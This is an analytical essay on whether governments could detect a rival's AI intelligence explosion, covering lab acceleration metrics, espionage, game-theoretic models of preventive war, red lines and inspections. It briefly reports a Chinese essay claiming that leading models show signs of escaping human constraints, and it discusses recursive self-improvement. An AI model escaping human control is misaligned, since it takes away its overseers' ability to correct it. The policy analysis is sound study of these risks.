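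Anthropic has also published figures on how much code its staff produce. Thomas Kwa of METR used them to try to infer how much faster its researchers were working, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code. If the amount of code more than doubles, the excess might reflect more research or just more code.

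A large change inside a laboratory can produce a fairly small one in its models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Her estimate depends on how much of models' past improvement came from more training compute and how much from better methods. If the two had contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Giving methods a somewhat larger share lowers the figure to about 2.5, and her range allows for other uncertainties.

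Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from computing for experiments. If both matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to

√(labour × experimental compute).

If compute kept growing as before, labour would have to increase 4 to 9 times, the square of 2 to 3. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra thinks they may now need to work about ten times as fast to sustain the doubling, though she calls this estimate very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a rival who watched only the models would see just a doubling, and only after AI had already transformed the research behind those models.

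### A threshold crossed on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. Four days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

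Anthropic wrote the threshold and had all the data, but still could not point to a measurement that showed when it had crossed it. A foreign government would find that harder. Expected progress is especially hard for it to judge because much of the evidence is developers' opinions about models that do not exist yet. The threshold is also well short of recursive self-improvement. METR's account mostly describes AI helping people do research, although Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

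### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI measures automation more directly, by recording which jobs its agents can finish. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

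In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. In October they succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some as much as $23,000.

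Two data points on short tasks are a poor basis for a forecast, but if the share of completed tasks kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 100% in early 2028, close to OpenAI's own target. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down while automation advanced. And a laboratory can't run without people until agents can do every kind of work it needs, or find a way to do without that work, so the 25% may matter more than the average.

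An analyst could not reconstruct any of these figures by testing OpenAI's released models alone, because the figures depend on which tasks the researchers assigned and how the company judged the results. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal the finished analysis or enough of the underlying records to repeat it.

### What a falling loss can show

On 22 November, OpenAI published another internal measure, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

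Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants laboratories to use perplexity for shared safety limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity record shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

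Something other than AI speeding up research might explain the jump. A forum user argues in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In support of this, the break in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition. If so, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up, but nobody can check that yet. The test sample is also small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the curve, though he doubts this.

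Loss can also miss very large advances, because it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capability index. At the index's recent pace, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress. A spy who had seen only OpenAI's loss record would have found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and might have concluded that the company had stopped making progress.

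Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that laboratories rarely share such data. If they stopped sharing it altogether, a rival would have to steal it, and some of the data would be easier to use than the rest.

| Measure | Recent result | What a rival would need if it were secret | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
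| Scores of Anthropic's internal models | Rising about 1.9 times as fast | Scores and the dates when staff got each model | Open-ended work |
| Tasks OpenAI's agents finish alone | 46%, up from 23% in seven months | Task records and the company's grading | Who decides what to research |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling about 7 times as fast | Results on one fixed text, for several models | Reinforcement learning |
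| Anthropic staff's own sense of their speed | About 12 times faster | Staff messages | Whether the models improve as quickly |

The loss figures would take up almost no space, but a rival could learn little from a single one. Companies split text into fragments differently and train on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable. A rival could follow one company's progress if it had results for a series of models on the same text. It could measure the loss itself if it had copies of the models as they were after pretraining.

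### The argument over the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion, their main red line for MAIM, from today's AI-assisted research. Nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026 clearly crosses that line. Hendrycks says the sign to look for is thousands of AIs doing the research, which he expects to be discernible and to last for months. However, both laboratories already run large numbers of agents for their own staff, and the difference at the red line would be how much of the work people still do.

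David Abecassis of MIRI objects that the recursion might go too fast for anyone to recognise it and respond. He also objects that the approach to it might be so gradual that no single step justifies an attack, which he compares to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in pieces too small to fight over. He expected the help AI gives researchers to increase smoothly. The Anthropic case supports this expectation, since the company, its outside assessor and Cotra described the same few months differently.

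The evidence on speed is less clear. METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published assessment. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would fit the range of months to years that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on, but it would leave little time for detection. With Anthropic's help, METR took 11 weeks to reach its conclusion, and did so about a year after progress had started to speed up. A foreign intelligence service that also took a year to detect the change could learn of a year-long recursion as it ended. If the recursion took three years, the same delay might leave time for diplomacy and several steps of the escalation ladder.

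States could set a limit earlier. Abecassis considers one on models *able* to do research alone, but ordinary progress in writing software could breach that limit too. He prefers limits on advanced chip production or on the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. These would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI much sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier red lines, enforced through inspections, and they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work. But they think some ambiguity can help. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and is probably more careful as a result. The example is a good answer to the claim that only precise threats deter. It is less help to the state making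 the threat, which still has to decide when to act and may not be able to see a rival's AI progress as clearly as a NATO commander can see a drone on radar.

Delaney has another reason to expect China to notice in time. AI progress has been fairly steady, so Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion is likely to take months to years. At that speed, the United States could gain a dangerous lead, but China would have time to see the trend. A very fast explosion could catch China by surprise. One so slow that American models never got far ahead would not give the United States a decisive advantage, so missing it would matter less.

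This is a reasonable argument that China would see American AI improving quickly, but a weaker one that China would know when the work had become autonomous. Delaney himself calls recursion a fuzzy and continuous red line. Some public measures showed the acceleration of 2026 by April, yet specialists were still arguing in November about its size and causes.

### What spies could learn

Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax" and think a well-resourced state could obtain their information. Delaney also doubts that American companies can keep China out. Neither source gives much evidence, and laboratories could tighten their security as the stakes rise. But a foreign intelligence service that had read everything METR read in autumn 2026 would have had good evidence of rapid progress, though some of it would have been misleading.

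For example, in informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast. A foreign analyst who assumed that progress was also 12 times faster would have overestimated it by a factor of six. Cotra's calculation shows that the two figures can be compatible, but an analyst reading a stolen message could easily miss the difference between them, particularly one who already feared recursive self-improvement.

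Individual employees disagreed as well. According to Brinsa, one told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. An intelligence service that had recruited only one of these people would have received an honest but partial explanation, whereas METR could ask follow-up questions and compare 15 answers.

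Stolen weights would let a rival test an unreleased model directly, which METR did not do at Anthropic. They would show how capable the model was at only one moment, and even that might be hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. To judge the pace of progress, the rival would need weights from several successive models and the dates when researchers began using them. Plans for the next training run might be more useful for estimating timing, though the run could be delayed.

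A state that stole weights might also have less reason to attack. Delaney suggests that if China could keep stealing American models deep into an intelligence explosion, it might expect to stay close enough behind that the United States never gained a decisive lead. China could still fall behind because it would have fewer chips to run the models on. An intelligence service in this position might advise its government to wait, but the advice would be sound only while the thefts continued.

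The best source on whether AI systems had begun improving AI on their own would probably be an insider who could report that people no longer chose the experiments or checked the results. An employee on the right team might notice this change quickly, even if it did not appear in benchmark scores. But such a person would be hard to find. Few employees of the Soviet germ-weapons institutes knew what the work was for, and a secret AI project could be even harder to penetrate if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would need to know.

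Anthropic and OpenAI published much of this evidence themselves, so a Chinese analyst can learn a great deal without stealing anything. An American analyst would probably have to spy on a Chinese laboratory to get the same figures.

### Would China recognise what it saw?

A government could have accurate reports from a rival's laboratory and still not understand them. Delaney writes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong and do not change their minds, China might put its effort into other designs and be unprepared for an American breakthrough, even after following the work that led to it. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1947, when they discounted signs of Soviet plutonium reactors.

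Some of that scepticism may be weakening. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese officials can therefore encounter the idea in a respected Party journal, but the essay does not show that the leadership accepts it, or that Chinese intelligence has decided what an intelligence explosion would look like from Beijing.

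People outside China also doubted the laboratories' warnings. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised anyone, because people inside the laboratories had been warning loudly that progress was accelerating. He writes that even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Many outsiders changed their minds only after an independent organisation examined the data. A Chinese analyst would have more reason than these outsiders to suspect that an American company's warning was advertising or a deception, and would have no trusted assessor to consult.

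## What a wrong estimate could cause, and what could reduce the error

A government that suspects a rival of nearing superintelligence must decide whether to act before it knows if its suspicion is correct. Even if it carefully weighs the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of waiting too long, it can end up attacking a project that is probably harmless.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is close to the threshold. Its analysts then see a warning sign, such as a laboratory suddenly moving most of its chips from serving customers to internal research. They believe that a rival close to the threshold would show this sign 80% of the time, and any other rival 15% of the time, perhaps while preparing an ordinary product.

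In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 50 and would show the sign in 40 of those. It would also show the sign in about 143 of the 950 situations in which it was not close. The chance that a rival showing the sign is really close is therefore

0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 22%.

Suppose that a strike would certainly stop the project and would do the attacker 1 unit of harm, including any retaliation, whether or not the rival was close. Waiting would do 10 units of harm if the rival was close and none if it was not. If p is the chance that the rival is close, waiting does 10 × p units of harm on average, so the government does better to strike whenever p is above 10%. An alarm puts p at 22%, so the government strikes, even though the alarm is more than three times as likely to be false as true. Over the 1,000 situations, it would launch about 143 needless attacks,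 stop 40 dangerous projects and miss 10 that raised no alarm.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the example | Chance the rival is close | Government strikes above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 10% | Strike |
| Government starts at 1%, not 5% | 5% | 10% | Wait |
| Half of harmless rivals show the sign | 8% | 10% | Wait |
| Only 40% of dangerous rivals show the sign | 12% | 10% | Strike |
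| Strike works 40% of the time | 22% | 25% | Wait |
| Missing a real threat costs 4 units | 22% | 25% | Wait |
| Missing a real threat costs 25 units | 22% | 4% | Strike |

In the last row of the table, the government would strike at its starting estimate of 5%, before its analysts had looked for any signs. MIRI points out that MAIM's proposers describe the stakes as permanent dominance for the winner and subjugation or death for everyone else. A government that believed this would rate the harm from a missed warning far above 25 units.

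A state that doubts a strike would work has a reason to wait. A developer can restart a sabotaged training run from the last good copy of the model, and David Abecassis of MIRI thinks most forms of sabotage would only cause delay. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

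If a covert operation meant a loss of a tenth of a unit and worked half the time, it would be worth trying at any estimate above 2%. That threshold is below the government's starting estimate, so the government would sabotage its rival more or less routinely. In two tabletop exercises Abecassis saw about a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He has not yet seen sabotage, or even air strikes, stop AI development in a game, though he acknowledges that he has seen only a few.

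Waiting for more evidence can give the government a much better basis for deciding. If a second sign were as reliable as the first and independent of it, seeing both would raise the chance to 60%, while seeing only the first would leave it at 6%. But signs often share a source or an assumption, and a second report from the same frightened engineer would add little to the first.

### Attacking when there is no sign

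The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a real rival decides whether to start a project knowing that it might be attacked. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models that decision. A state secretly chooses whether to pay for a weapons programme that would shift power in its favour. Its opponent has some chance of detecting the programme, and then decides whether to attack.

In this model, the state does not start a programme if detection is certain, because it knows it would be attacked, so there is no war. If detection is unreliable, the state may gamble on finishing the weapon before anyone notices. Its opponent knows this and may attack without having seen anything. The model has no false warnings, so every mistaken attack happens because the opponent saw no sign of a programme but still suspected one. American agencies reasoned similarly about Iraq in 2002.

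The equations in Debs and Monteiro's appendix show how much detection matters. Let s be the chance of detecting a programme. Let c be the cost of a war and k the cost of the programme, both as shares of what the finished weapon would gain for one side and take from the other. When neither side has a clearly best choice, the state arms with probability

c ÷ (1 − s + cs),

and an opponent that has seen nothing holds back with probability

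k ÷ (1 − s).

With an invented c of 10% and k of 20%, the results are:

| Chance of detecting a programme | State arms | Opponent attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 25% | 13% | 74% | 86% |
| 50% | 18% | 64% | 77% |
| 75% | 31% | 38% | 36% |
| Above 80% | Never | Never | None |

Better detection makes attacks rarer and less often mistaken. Up to a point, it also makes arming more common, because a state with good detection is less likely to attack when it sees nothing, and its rival takes advantage of this by arming in secret. Arming stops only when detection is so good that a secret programme is no longer worthwhile.

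That last step may not be achievable for AI. A bomb programme is a pure expense, but AI development can pay for itself, so k could be very small. If k were 2%, detection would have to exceed 98% before the temptation disappeared. The model is also a simplification that assumes each government knows the other's costs. Its attack probabilities require the opponent to be unpredictable, which real governments may not manage. The high attack figures come from the invented inputs, and a higher c would lower the share of attacks that are mistaken.

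 A low k matters most, because an opponent has to attack often to make a cheap programme unattractive.

### Waiting until the rival looks close

Governments usually know that a rival is working on a weapon and are unsure how far it has got. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study a state that already has a new weapon and watches a rival try to copy it. The rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the weapon once it has it. In the model, the first state attacks if

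(δ ÷ (1 − δ)) × λ × (shift in power − total cost of war) > 1 − p + c.

Here λ is the rival's chance of success in each period, p is the first state's chance of winning a war now, and c is that state's cost of fighting. The shift in power is how far p would fall if the rival succeeded, and δ is how much the states value the next period compared with this one.

Suppose the rival's success would cut the first state's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, each side would lose 10% of what is at stake by fighting, and δ is 0.9. The first state then attacks if the rival has more than an 11% chance of succeeding in the next period. If each side would lose 15%, the threshold would rise to 28%. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting exceeded the shift in power, the first state would never attack, even if it knew that the rival was about to succeed.

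A rival's project usually becomes more likely to succeed as work advances, so a state has reason to put off war until the rival looks close, but the rival may finish first. Bas and Coe argue that this helps to explain why President Truman let the Soviet Union get the bomb, since American officials expected the Soviets to take much longer. Other historians put more weight on moral qualms and on how unready the United States was for war.

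In the model, war can also start before either side has the weapon, a situation closer to that of the United States and China. A state may attack then if it expects the new technology to favour its rival and thinks a later war is likely anyway. The suggested example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel did not yet have a deliverable nuclear weapon, though the role of its nuclear programme in the war is disputed.

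*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear programme as having an early stage and a final stage. A rival state only occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. Suppose the programme has a 10% chance each year of entering the final stage and, once there, a 20% chance each year of producing a bomb. Analysts start out certain that it is in the early stage and then learn nothing more. By the formula in the paper's appendix, they should estimate the chance that it has reached the final stage at 8% after one year, 14% after two and 26% after five. If a government's policy were to attack once this estimate passed 10%, it would do so in the second year, even though its analysts had learned nothing new.

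In this example the chance never rises above 44%, because a programme that had entered the final stage long ago would probably have produced a bomb by now. If the final stage were much faster, with success 80% likely each year, the chance would never reach 3%. The rival would usually finish before anyone became very suspicious. For AI, the final stage might be an intelligence recursion. A short recursion would leave little time for suspicion to build, but also little time to stop it. A government that foresaw this might attack during the early stage instead.

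Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a fast race is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks fast competition makes companies and governments neglect safety. The formula gives some support to Kreps's view on the risk of a mistaken attack, but none to her view on openness, since a state in a fast race has strong reasons to hide its progress.

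Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress together explain how most confrontations between a suspected state and a possible attacker end. They also warn that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, can encourage a state to try for the bomb. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes from this that governments should judge each measure by its likely effect on each country.

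These models fit nuclear weapons better than AI. In the 2016 model, everyone learns at once when the rival has succeeded. With superintelligence there might be no such moment, and a government could keep worrying about a threshold its rival had already passed or would never reach.

### What the mistakes could lead to

A needless attack could start a war that neither side wanted. Rehman and colleagues call MAIM "unilateral and coercive" and doubt that intelligence on a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total power is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect people to come to accept this view, as they did mutual assured destruction, which would once have sounded absurd. Their reply holds when the rival is making such a bid, but in the invented example about 143 of the 183 governments under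 attack were not.

Retaliation could also hit the wrong country. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state can threaten to punish an attack only if it can tell who carried it out, which may be impossible after a cyberattack or covert sabotage. Training runs can also fail because of ordinary faults, and if a laboratory mistook one for sabotage, its government might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

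The harm from a missed warning is less certain. It would be catastrophic if sole possession of superintelligence allowed a state to disarm its rivals, but much smaller if James Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation would remain possible. The chance of going undetected also affects how states behave beforehand. Mazarr points out that a state that built superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat of sabotage might make states hurry.

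Each government's fear of the other can be dangerous even if neither is close to superintelligence. In the earlier invented example, waiting might also carry a one-in-ten chance that the rival strikes first, causing a loss of 5 units. If attacking would remove that risk, the risk adds half a unit to the average loss from waiting, and the government's threshold for striking falls from 10% to 5%. Its rival can make the same calculation and become more likely to strike, which lowers the first government's threshold further.

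Root (2026) reaches a similarly gloomy result using game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what its rival does. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls.

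Exercises with human players give some idea of how officials might behave. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence. Those who thought the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. These procedures are slow, but they let dissenting agencies be heard. Even so, the State Department's intelligence bureau was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002 and failed to change the outcome.

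States that feared sabotage might then hide even their commercial data centres, which would make later estimates worse. If many harmless projects were hidden, analysts would learn much less from finding one, just as the warning sign in the example means little if half of harmless rivals show it. Fear of attack also made Iraq's nuclear work harder to see after the raid on Osirak, although Iraq did have something to hide.

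### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI's essay sets three conditions for a red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, other states must be able to see when someone crosses it, and everyone must know where it is. Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research fails the second condition, so he prefers a line at chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Analysts would still make mistakes, but mainly about whether a building existed or how large it was, which they can check with another photograph.

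Setting a limit earlier does not make the activity it forbids more dangerous. A data centre that breaks the limit may be serving ordinary customers, so a government that used force to uphold the limit would attack many harmless sites. Enforcement would make more sense if both sides had already agreed to the limit, since breaking an agreement is some evidence of bad intent. The country with fewer chips might also see the limit as a way to keep it behind.

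Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on hardware. Judging by DeepSeek's R1, a limit that was safe one year might be too loose two years later. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring more small sites under a rule that governments could no longer enforce with satellites.

### Inspections and the problem of getting them

A state making slow progress would like its rivals to know it, but saying so won't convince them because, as Bas and Coe explain, a state making fast progress would say the same. Thorough inspections can verify the claim. A refusal ought to look suspicious, since a state making fast progress has reason to put inspections off, but harmless states also have reasons to refuse. Inspectors could steal commercial secrets, and rivals could use their reports to choose targets for an attack.

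Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compare a world in which outsiders can verify a state's weapons with one in which they cannot. They find that doubt can deter an attack and produce an outcome that neither side could improve for itself without harming the other, but only under limited conditions. Otherwise, doubt leads to arming and war. Saddam Hussein tried to benefit from doubt about his weapons and was overthrown.

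AI would be harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets, because the same systems have military and civilian uses. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, using watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety measures. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets.

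Such marks would help analysts judge the purpose of a declared system. They would be less useful for detecting a recursion, which could begin in a commercial laboratory with no military customers. Inspectors might also fail to recognise one, since METR found Anthropic's data hard to interpret even with the company's help.

MIRI calls threatening sabotage to win inspections circular, because a state needs the inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line. Abecassis thinks a state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but he regards this as unprecedented and close to blackmail. A rival that gave in would also have a strong incentive to cheat.

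One answer is that states can escalate gradually to show each other what they will not tolerate. A government can react mildly to one kind of project and more strongly to another, and neither side needs perfect information to begin. Abecassis partly accepts this, since he thinks small steps could at least convince a rival that the threats were serious.

Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a rival. The Stuxnet worm, for example, hid its effects from the Iranian operators. A rival can take sabotage as a warning only if it knows that the sabotage happened, who did it and which activity provoked it. The saboteur would have to tell the rival this, at least in private, and might have to reveal how it got in.

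History suggests that partial intelligence can lead to inspections, but the better examples involve states that expected to gain something by agreeing. Evidence from ordinary spying helped get foreign experts into Libya, which already wanted a deal. North Korea opened Kumchang-ri in return for food aid. Iran, by contrast, restricted inspections after the United States and Israel bombed it.

### Restraint and resilience

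Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and support that promise by working together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He thinks this is possible because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery would take time to test and manufacture, so no country would gain complete control all at once.

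If Mazarr is right that change will be gradual, states seldom have a good reason to strike a rival, and a false alarm should be easier to correct. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. AI's effect on the company's research grew gradually, but the company's pace of progress roughly doubled in about a year. Mazarr accepts that governments act on what they believe, and that leaders who expected a sudden change might strike even if none was coming.

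Promises of restraint are also least convincing when they are most needed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is especially likely if a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. In that case, a frightened rival has little reason to keep its own promise. They argue that a state can reduce the problem by not racing, because racing encourages its rivals to race too. Slower development would also give analysts more time to notice a mistake.

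Resilience reduces the damage from a wrong estimate but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that investing in resilience is also in a country's own interest, because countries able to withstand accidents and misuse will gain more from AI in the long run.

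Each half of the Rideout strategy would make a strike less attractive in the invented example. If defences cut a strike's chance of success to 40%, or if a government could limit the harm from a missed warning to 4 units, a 22% chance would no longer be enough to justify a strike.

Resilience depends on the threat being survivable. If a rival's AI scientists constantly produced new weapons, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, today's preparations might soon be useless. Resilience looks much more promising if Fearon is right that a nuclear power could still retaliate. It would be sensible under either view, since it might also buy time, but it offers the most protection if superintelligence is less decisive.

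Some resilience measures would make estimates less accurate. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, even though he also wants better intelligence on China. If both countries hid their data centres, each would be safer from attack but less able to tell whether the other was close to the threshold. Stronger buildings, better computer security and spare capacity would protect a project without hiding it.
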